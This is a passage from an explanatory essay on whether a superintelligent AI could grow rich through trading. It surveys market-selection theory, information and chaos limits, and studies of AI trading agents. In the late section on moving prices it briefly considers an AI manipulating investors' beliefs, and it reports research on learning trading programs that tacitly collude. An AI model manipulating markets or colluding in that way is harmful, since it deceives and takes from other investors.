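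Saving can also outweigh accuracy. In Blume and Easley's model, a trader's long-run success depends on a survival index, which is the natural logarithm of its discount factor minus the relative entropy between the truth and its beliefs. The discount factor is the weight the trader gives to the next period compared with this one. Suppose the trader who correctly believes the probability is 0.6 has a discount factor of 0.95, so it spends 5% of its wealth each period, while the trader who believes it is 0.5 has a discount factor of 0.97 and spends 3%. Their indices are −0.0513 and −0.0506. The worse predictor has the higher index, so it eventually holds almost all the wealth, and the price settles at 50 cents instead of the correct 60.

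A superintelligence might consume very little, which would help its wealth grow. But if it had to pay for its computers out of its winnings, those payments would slow that growth just as consumption does.

Market selection can fail even when markets are complete and everyone is equally patient. The standard theory uses one number to describe both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another. Borovička (2020) lets the two differ in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, and finds that people with less accurate beliefs can then survive, or even end up with everything, for a broad range of plausible preferences.

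The formulas in QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture on his work, show how this happens. Suppose the economy's growth has a volatility of 2% a year. One investor knows the true average growth rate, while an optimist overestimates it by 0.2 percentage points. Both have a risk aversion of 5 and are fairly willing to postpone consumption (an elasticity of 1.5). While the optimist's share of total wealth is tiny, three things affect how fast it grows:

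- The optimist borrows to hold twice as much of the risky asset, and earns an extra 0.2 percentage points a year for bearing the risk.
- The larger swings in the optimist's wealth cost about 0.06 points a year.
- The optimist expects high returns and so saves more, which adds 0.15 points.

The optimist's wealth therefore grows about 0.29 percentage points a year faster than the accurate investor's. With these numbers, it still grows faster on average even when the optimist owns nearly everything, so the optimist eventually drives out the accurate investor. If the optimist overestimated growth by a full percentage point, neither would ever drive out the other. These processes are very slow, since an advantage of 0.29 points takes about 240 years to double the optimist's relative wealth. They also require the accurate investor to keep the same attitude to risk and saving while it falls behind,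 which an AI designed to maximise its long-run share of wealth would not do.

The simplest defence is not to bet. In the example with two tickets, if the trader who assigns probability 0.5 ignores that belief and divides its money in proportion to the prices, it owns equal numbers of both tickets. It then collects the same amount whatever happens, and its share of total wealth never changes. Like the coin-tosser's security strategy in matching pennies, this works however intelligent the opponent is. An ordinary investor can do something similar by holding shares in every company in proportion to its market value.

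Even partly trusting prices helps a trader keep up with better predictors. If the price is close to 60 cents, a trader who averages it with a private belief of 0.5 acts on a belief of 0.55 and falls behind only a quarter as fast as if they had acted on the private belief alone. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* studies market selection when some traders let the market's consensus influence their beliefs in an imperfectly rational way. It gives conditions under which traders with opposite biases can balance each other in the long run instead of one of them taking everything.

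If everyone else followed the market, the better predictor would have nobody to bet against. In Blume and Easley's example, the price would immediately move to 60 cents, and the better predictor would own the same mix of tickets as everyone else and would have taken nothing from them.

### Taking wealth and creating it

Even a trader who wins everything can't gain more than the other traders own. Kelly's formula implies that a dollar would become a trillion after about 1,370 bets. But the next bet would be for $200 billion, and somebody would have to stake the same amount against it. Blume and Easley keep the total fixed in their examples so that the only risk is "who gets what, not how much is to be gotten".

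Trading profits of this kind are transfers from other people, so they can't exceed what those people put at risk, which is less than what they own. Owning everything would mean having a 100% share of the economy, so the trader's wealth would still be limited by the economy's size. A trader with 99% of a fixed economy would have about a tenth as much as one with 10% of an economy a hundred times larger.

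Creating wealth has no such limit. Suppose an AI designs a drug that is worth $10 billion more to patients than it costs to make, and earns a $4 billion profit by selling it. The patients are $6 billion better off, and the AI's profit didn't come from another trader's loss. Pinky planned to earn its capital by doing useful work like this. Wentworth's idea of selling contracts that help traders make deals they currently miss would also create wealth.

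Prediction can also create wealth. An accurate share price can help a company with a promising drug raise money, or stop investors from wasting money on a bad one. But the trader's profit is a poor measure of this benefit. A trader who learns the result of a trial an hour before everyone else may make a fortune, even though nobody could have used the more accurate price during that hour.

### A limit for traders with limited computing power

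Barron and Cover's theorem leaves out the work of turning data into predictions. Noguer i Alonso (2026) tries to account for it in *Financial Epiplexity*, a theoretical preprint. Epiplexity is a recent term for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can find in data. He measures a trading model's usefulness by how well it compresses the data. He adds the number of bits needed to describe the model to the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. The model's net gain is the number of bits by which this total falls below the total for a simple benchmark.

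In the preprint's example, a market switches between good and bad periods, and a credit indicator matches the current state 60% of the time. Each observation then saves 0.029 bits, the same as with the noisy wire. If describing the model takes 100 bits, the savings exceed that only after about 3,400 daily observations, or more than 13 years of trading. By this measure, a real pattern may be useless if the market changes before then.

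Noguer i Alonso converts bits into a limit on the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's average return above a safe asset's, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. In the example, 0.029 bits a day would allow an annual Sharpe ratio of at most about 3.2 if the trader could turn all the information into profit, and 1.6 if costs and other obstacles wasted three-quarters of it. A claimed Sharpe ratio of 6 would require at least 0.1 bits a day. This limit could help expose implausible trading records. But it doesn't rule out enormous profits, because a trader who could turn all of 0.1 bits a day into growth would double its wealth every ten days.

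The main theorem limits a trader's total extra growth to the net gain plus an allowance for the length of its trading program, apart from luck that averages out to zero. But Noguer i Alonso assumes the crucial economic step, that in any period a trader can't turn an improvement in its forecasts into more growth than Kelly's formula would give. The proof then adds up the periods, counting the information a trader needs to decide when to switch its model on and off.

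The allowance can be large. For a trader that always uses its model, the net gain subtracts the model's length and the allowance adds it back, so the result is little more than the original assumption added up over time. A neural network may take millions of bits to describe, and a million bits would permit a million doublings. The preprint acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure the length of such programs, and recommends using the limits to check and rank strategies, not as exact figures.

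The preprint also assumes that a trader's remaining advantage shrinks exponentially as its rivals' computing power grows, and that this power grows steadily. The advantage then halves at regular intervals, whatever its original size. If it halves every two years, about 3% is left after ten. The regular halving follows immediately from the assumptions, which the preprint doesn't test against market data.

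Noguer i Alonso's results on crowding are more substantive. He proves that traders choosing between predictive signals tend to crowd into the most valuable ones. In one version of his example, one signal is worth twice as much as another, and each signal's value to a trader falls as more traders use it. With moderately strong crowding, 78% of traders choose the better signal, although their combined profit would be highest if 64% did. Their combined profit is still only about 2% below its maximum.

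In another of his models, traders keep buying computing power to stay ahead of each other. Nobody gains an advantage, and everyone's existing strategies lose value faster. He also claims that traders with similar models reveal their shared information to the market more quickly, but leaves the full derivation for later work.

These effects depend on rivals being able to catch up. A single superintelligence far ahead of everyone else might keep its advantage for a long time. Many traders using copies of the same AI would quickly compete away each other's profits, a point the preprint makes about trading agents built on the same AI models.

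An upper limit on a trader's earnings doesn't guarantee that the trader will earn anything. In *Can artificial intelligence beat the stock market?*, Song and Jain (2022) model an economy in which AI investors predict the future more accurately than traditional ones. They find that the AI investors don't always beat the market in the long run and may even die out, depending on the market's characteristics. This is closer to Borovička's result than to Sandroni's. It shows that such an outcome is possible in a model, but not how likely it is in any real market.

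## Is intelligence enough, or do information, capital and speed matter more?

Song and Jain assume that their AI investors predict better than everyone else, but a real trader has to get that advantage from somewhere. A superintelligence could read every company report in every language, notice patterns that no analyst has looked for, and run thousands of studies at once. It could also earn its first capital without trading, by selling work or starting companies, as Pinky planned to do in Wentworth's story. But it could read only what someone has written down, and it would need an account, money and a fast connection before it could trade on what it knew.

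### What cheap research is worth

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't reflect all available information if research costs money. *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (Simonian, 2026) explains their paradox. If prices already reflected everything, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices would never come to reflect the information. Markets therefore settle at a level of mispricing just large enough to repay the people who look for it.

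Kyle's model gives a sense of the amounts. Take the single auction from earlier, where the asset's value has a standard deviation of $2 and noise trading has one of a million shares, but let anyone pay to learn the exact value. If N traders do so and compete, each expects to make

$2 million / (√N × (N + 1))

before paying for the research, and the price is left with a typical error of $2/√(N + 1).

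If the research costs $100,000, six traders will buy it. Each makes about $117,000, but a seventh buyer would reduce each trader's takings to about $94,000, less than the research costs. The remaining error is 76 cents. If the research costs only $1,000, 158 traders buy it and the error shrinks to 16 cents. Their combined takings fall from $700,000 to $158,000.

If an AI can do this research for nothing while everyone else still pays $100,000, one human drops out and the AI takes the place. The AI makes $117,000, while each remaining human keeps $17,000 after paying for the research. Free research alone doesn't let the AI drive the others out. If it were the only informed trader, it would make $1 million, but a human could then pay for the research and make $471,000 by joining in. The AI's bigger advantage is that it could study thousands of other assets at the same time, though this advantage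 lasts only while cheap research is rare.

Simonian expects language models to reduce the cost of some kinds of research more than others. The models read public documents quickly, but they can't see a hedge fund's private data or replace an investor's contacts. He also argues that cheap research could make markets less efficient, because AI systems will find patterns that are only coincidences, and many systems will trade on the same patterns. The calculation above leaves this out because it assumes that research always finds the truth.

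### What nobody can know

Research often can't reveal an asset's exact value. For example, before a drug's trial, nobody has measured how well it works in patients. A superintelligence might infer more from published biology than any analyst could, but learning the rest requires giving patients the drug and waiting.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that some things stay unpredictable even after careful measurement, because small uncertainties grow exponentially in chaotic systems. Weather forecasts, for example, are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than the historical average for the time of year. Better instruments help less than one might expect, because each extra day of forecast requires multiplying their precision by the same factor.

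A companion post, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, argues that chaos limits anyone's skill at the game. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disc. If a player knows the position to within a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, the uncertainty reaches nearly four centimetres after eight collisions. Measuring a thousand times more finely, to about the width of an atom, extends the forecast by only four collisions.

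The essay also appeared on a discussion forum as *The Power of Intelligence*, where one reader replied that good pinball players keep the ball where they can control it instead of trying to predict its whole path. Others pointed out that tiny nudges can steer a chaotic system, but only while someone keeps measuring and nudging it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a separate reply, objects that the argument proves too much, since humans also live in a chaotic world and still make plans that work. The answer depends on how many predictable patterns people have yet to find, which chaos theory doesn't settle.

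Traders need less accuracy than pinball players do, since Kelly's gambler could grow rich by being right only 60% of the time. They also only need to predict better than the market. If the market can predict a frost ten days ahead and an AI can predict it twelve days ahead, the AI has two days to buy orange juice futures, even if no one can predict the weather any further ahead. Chaos limits the forecasts of everyone the AI trades against as well as its own.

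### An AI that sees only prices

Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Trading*, a theoretical study presented in July, ask when an AI that learns from market prices can outperform human traders. In their model, one asset trades repeatedly and takes a new random value each time. Besides noise traders, there are three kinds of trader:

- **Naive humans** each have a private clue about the value and interpret it correctly, but ignore what the price reveals about other people's clues. The study calls them "cursed".
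- **Sophisticated humans** combine their own clue with the price. At each level of sophistication, they assume that the other sophisticated traders are one step behind them. At the limit of this reasoning they are perfectly rational.
- **AI traders** have no clues. Each experiments with simple rules for how much to buy at each price, and gradually favours the rules that have earned the most.

Dou and colleagues prove that the AI traders end up behaving, on average, like a perfectly rational investor who can see only the price, provided they experiment enough and don't affect each other's results too strongly.

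Even so, the most sophisticated humans always earn more than the AI. Each trader pays a cost of γx²/2 to trade x units, where γ is a constant. If the price is p and the trader's best estimate of the value is E, the most profitable trade is (E − p)/γ units, and its expected profit is (E − p)²/(2γ). The AI estimates the value from the price alone, while the sophisticated humans also use a private clue, so they can find mispricings that the AI can't.

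The AI beats the naive humans if the price is a better guide to the value than a single private clue. Suppose 30% of these traders are naive, 30% are fully sophisticated and 40% are AI, the proportions the study uses in its illustrations. Suppose also that γ is 1, and that the value and the errors in the clues each have a standard deviation of 1. If noise trading has a standard deviation of 0.1, the price is four times as precise as a clue, and the AI does better than the naive humans, though the sophisticated humans still earn about five times as much as the AI. If noise trading rises to 0.4, the price is less than half as precise as a clue, and the naive humans do better than the AI.

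Naive humans also win when their clues are very good, because they then hardly need the price, and when their clues are very poor, because the price then contains little information for the AI to learn from. The AI wins only when the clues are between these extremes and noise trading is light.

An AI's profits also shrink as more copies of it trade. All the copies draw the same conclusion from the price, so they buy together and close the price gap they hoped to profit from. In the example with light noise trading, ten times as many AI traders would each earn about a twenty-first as much, so together they would make less than half of what the original group made. As more copies are added, each one's profit falls toward zero. In the model, each copy is too small to move the price on its own, but one owner controlling all the copies could limit their total trading, as Medallion limits its size.

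The AI in this model is a very simple program that can't read the news or study a company, so its defeat doesn't show that a superintelligence would lose to human traders. But a superintelligence that also had only the price to go on could do no better, because the simple program already learns to use the price as well as possible. It would need information beyond the price to beat the sophisticated humans.

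### When the learners get in each other's way

*(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) tests a more advanced kind of trader, which uses neural networks to learn by trial and error, in a simulated market based on data for ten American stocks. It compares this trader's results with a calculation of what a rational trader would do with the same public information and a full understanding of how the market works. Any shortfall in the learning trader's results must therefore come from imperfect learning.

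The AI traders learned the right general behaviour, buying more when public signals were favourable and trading more cautiously when they had more money. But they fell further short of the rational trader as their number or wealth grew. Each one's experiments moved prices at random, which made it harder for the others to learn what worked. The traders didn't cut back enough as they grew richer, and they traded too aggressively as competition increased. Gufler and colleagues warn that testing a single AI on past prices could therefore exaggerate what many would earn when trading at the same time.

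A more intelligent learner could avoid some of these mistakes, and its profits would then approach those of the rational trader. The rational trader's profits also shrink when there are more rivals.

### How language models have traded

Language models can use news and company filings as well as prices. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested six small and medium-sized models in replays of the American stock market during the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Each of the 91 runs started with $100,000. The models could hold up to ten of 56 large stocks, traded every fifth day, and paid 0.05% on each trade plus an allowance for price impact and other costs.

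In 2026, when the models didn't know which companies they were trading, their average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%. An S&P 500 index fund returned 12.1%, and a simple rule that followed price trends returned 19%. The models lost less than the index in 2022, mainly because they kept much of their money in cash. Wang estimated each run's alpha, the return not explained by general market movements and investment styles. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. The models' choices were about as good as picking random stocks from the same industries on the same days. When Wang removed the news headlines in tests of two models, their total returns fell by an average of only 0.3 percentage points.

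The results can't rule out modest skill, because a single run's alpha has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year. They also can't reliably show which model is best, because two runs of the same model, differing only in a random setting, ended 5.2 points apart on average.

Earlier tests may have looked better because information from the future leaked into them. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company news and sells short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date alone, even though many of the headlines had come out after the market closed. When the rule could use headlines only after publication, it lost 0.067% per trade. Models may also recall past market moves from their training data. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna could guess fairly well which stocks had risen or fallen during 2022. Sury's *Keeping Humans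 in the Loop* describes another paper in which the best agents' performance fell by at least half when they were tested on the period after their training data ended.

Live trading avoids both problems. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events such as elections and the weather. Over 57 days and 2,916 trades, all six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money. On Polymarket, a similar exchange where they could search for their own markets, they lost an average of only 1.1% in a month, though one of them never traded. Doing more research didn't lead to better results. Four newer models traded with simulated money for three days, which is too short to show whether they were better.

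The gap between buying and selling prices in these markets is often two to five cents on a contract that pays at most $1, so even a model whose forecasts matched market prices would lose money if it traded often. The trial had no random trader for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from bad forecasts. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) treats the losses as a reason to use the model only for forecasting and let separate software enforce limits on risk.

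Some live tests have been more favourable. *StockBench* (2025) tested models on four months of data from after their training, and most beat a buy-and-hold return of 0.4%. Several made more than 2%, but that is a small lead over one short period, and the models designed for step-by-step reasoning weren't consistently better. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), some agents made money, but one trading program's return on Tesla shares ranged from −39% to +22% depending on which language model it used. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that models with high scores on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, didn't necessarily trade better.

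Models have done better in forecasting contests. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schoenegger and others, in which the combined forecasts of twelve models were about as accurate as those of 925 people on 31 questions. But matching a crowd isn't enough to make money, because the market price is already a kind of crowd forecast. If a contract that pays $1 costs 52 cents to buy and sells for 48, a buyer profits on average only if the true chance is above 52%, before fees.

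### Trading with tomorrow's newspaper

*Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) describes a game run by the investment firm Elm Wealth, in which every player sees the same *Wall Street Journal* front page a day early, with any mention of market moves removed. Players then bet on the stock market and 30-year government bonds, and they can borrow to increase their bets. The game covers 15 days from different years.

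In the original trial, 120 adults with financial training received $50 each. They broke even on average, and about one in six lost everything. Five very successful professional traders more than doubled their starting money on average. Differences in skill had a large effect when everyone had the same information, though five people is a tiny sample.

Elm Wealth later had language models play ten times each with an imaginary $1 million. The strongest available versions predicted better and finished richer:

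| Model | Standard: correct bets | Standard: final wealth | Strongest: correct bets | Strongest: final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 60.7% | $2.59 million | 67.9% | $3.34 million |
| ChatGPT | 54.3% | $1.47 million | 62.6% | $2.76 million |
| Gemini | 42.3% | $0.49 million | 55.3% | $0.53 million |

The ten games used the same 15 days, so each model faced only 30 different bets. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 20 of the 30 right about once in twenty attempts. The models may also have remembered some of the dates, although Elm Wealth told them to rely on general reasoning.

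The stronger Gemini made an average of 8.3% a day but still lost nearly half its money. It bet far too much, like the overconfident gambler in the section on Kelly, so its daily returns had a standard deviation of 53%. When Elm Wealth told the models to read its book on how much to invest, they bet less and Gemini finished with $1.30 million, though their predictions hardly changed. Better reasoning, or just better instructions, can therefore correct bad bet sizing.

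### A stronger bargainer

An intelligent agent can also earn money by getting better prices in private deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees each gave an AI agent a budget of $100 and a list of things to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated without further human help. In the run where employees actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

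Anthropic ran the market three more times. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus users completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

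The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as the Opus users did, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. The Haiku users had no obvious loss to learn from, unlike the volunteers in the money-pump experiments.

This is the clearest evidence here that a stronger model earns more, but the sample was small and came from one company, and Anthropic was testing its own products. The advantage was also limited, because sellers had told their agents the lowest price they would accept and buyers could always walk away. A better bargainer could only take a larger share of what both sides gained from a deal. Anthropic found that 46% of the people it asked would pay for such an agent, so a capable AI might earn more by charging to negotiate for others than by bargaining for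 itself.

### Moving the price instead of predicting it

A trader can also profit by changing other people's minds. Suppose a superintelligence discovers that the drug company has hidden a dangerous side effect. It borrows 100,000 shares and sells them at $10, then publishes its evidence. The price falls to $6, and it buys the shares back, making $400,000 before costs. By publishing, it avoids having to wait for others to discover the problem.

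Causing a large fall in share prices doesn't guarantee a large profit. In January 2023 the short-selling firm Hindenburg Research accused the Indian conglomerate Adani Group of fraud, which Adani denied. The group's companies lost more than $100 billion in market value over the next few weeks. Hindenburg later said it had made about $4.1 million from an investor's bets against the group. Short sellers profit only on the shares they have managed to borrow and sell, and they need collateral in case the price rises.

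US law generally allows people to publish honest research after selling short. It forbids them to deceive investors with false or misleading statements, or to trade in ways that create a false impression of demand. European rules also require people who recommend investments to disclose their interests. Other investors can discount claims from someone who gains if the price falls, and share lenders can charge more or ask for their shares back. An exchange can pause trading if the price drops too fast.

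A superintelligence might still be unusually persuasive. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain could make some human behaviour too unpredictable for precise, long-term manipulation. One reader replied that even humans can already manipulate people easily. Persuading only some investors can be enough to move a price. But a trader who published false research would find it harder to move prices the next time.

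Informed traders can also keep profits high by competing less. In Kyle's auction, ten competing insiders with the same information make about $575,000 between them, but they would make $1 million if they traded as one. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found in simulations that simple learning programs can come to compete less without communicating.

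They found that the programs hold back for two reasons. When noise trading is light and prices aren't very efficient, the programs learn to trade gently until an unusual price suggests that one of them has traded aggressively, and then they all trade aggressively for a while. The threat of this punishment keeps them trading gently. In other markets, they hold back because they learn badly. A program that loses money on a bold trade through bad luck may never try it again, while one that gets lucky repeats the trade often enough to learn its true value. The programs therefore become too cautious, which raises their combined profit.

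Goldstein (2026) points out that regulators detect human collusion by looking for explicit communication or shared intent, which these programs may not need. Even so, they can't take more from Kyle's auction than one well-informed trader could.

### What more intelligence would fix

Greater intelligence would probably reduce the errors that cost language models money in these tests, such as betting too much or reacting to news that is already in the price. It could also help an AI raise capital, but investors would want evidence that it was skilled and not just lucky. If its results varied as much as those of Wang's agents, an AI that beat the market by 5% a year would need more than eight years to show skill by the usual statistical standard, while one that beat it by 50% would need about a month. An AI with exceptional skill could therefore attract money quickly, but one with a small advantage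 might do better to earn its capital through ordinary work.

Speed is harder to gain by thinking. Many American futures trade near Chicago, while the main stock exchanges have their computers in New Jersey, about 1,200 kilometres away. A radio signal covers that distance in about 4 thousandths of a second, but light in a glass fibre takes about 6. A trader using fibre will react to a price change in Chicago later than traders using radio, however intelligent it is. It could rent a radio link, or look for mispricings that last for days instead.

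An AI also needs a broker and trading partners, and it can't force either to deal with it. It couldn't recover data nobody has collected, though it might choose better experiments and run them more cheaply. If it wanted to know whether a drug prevented heart attacks over five years, it might design a trial with fewer patients, or find an early sign in their blood that predicted the result. Without such a sign, it would have to wait five years.
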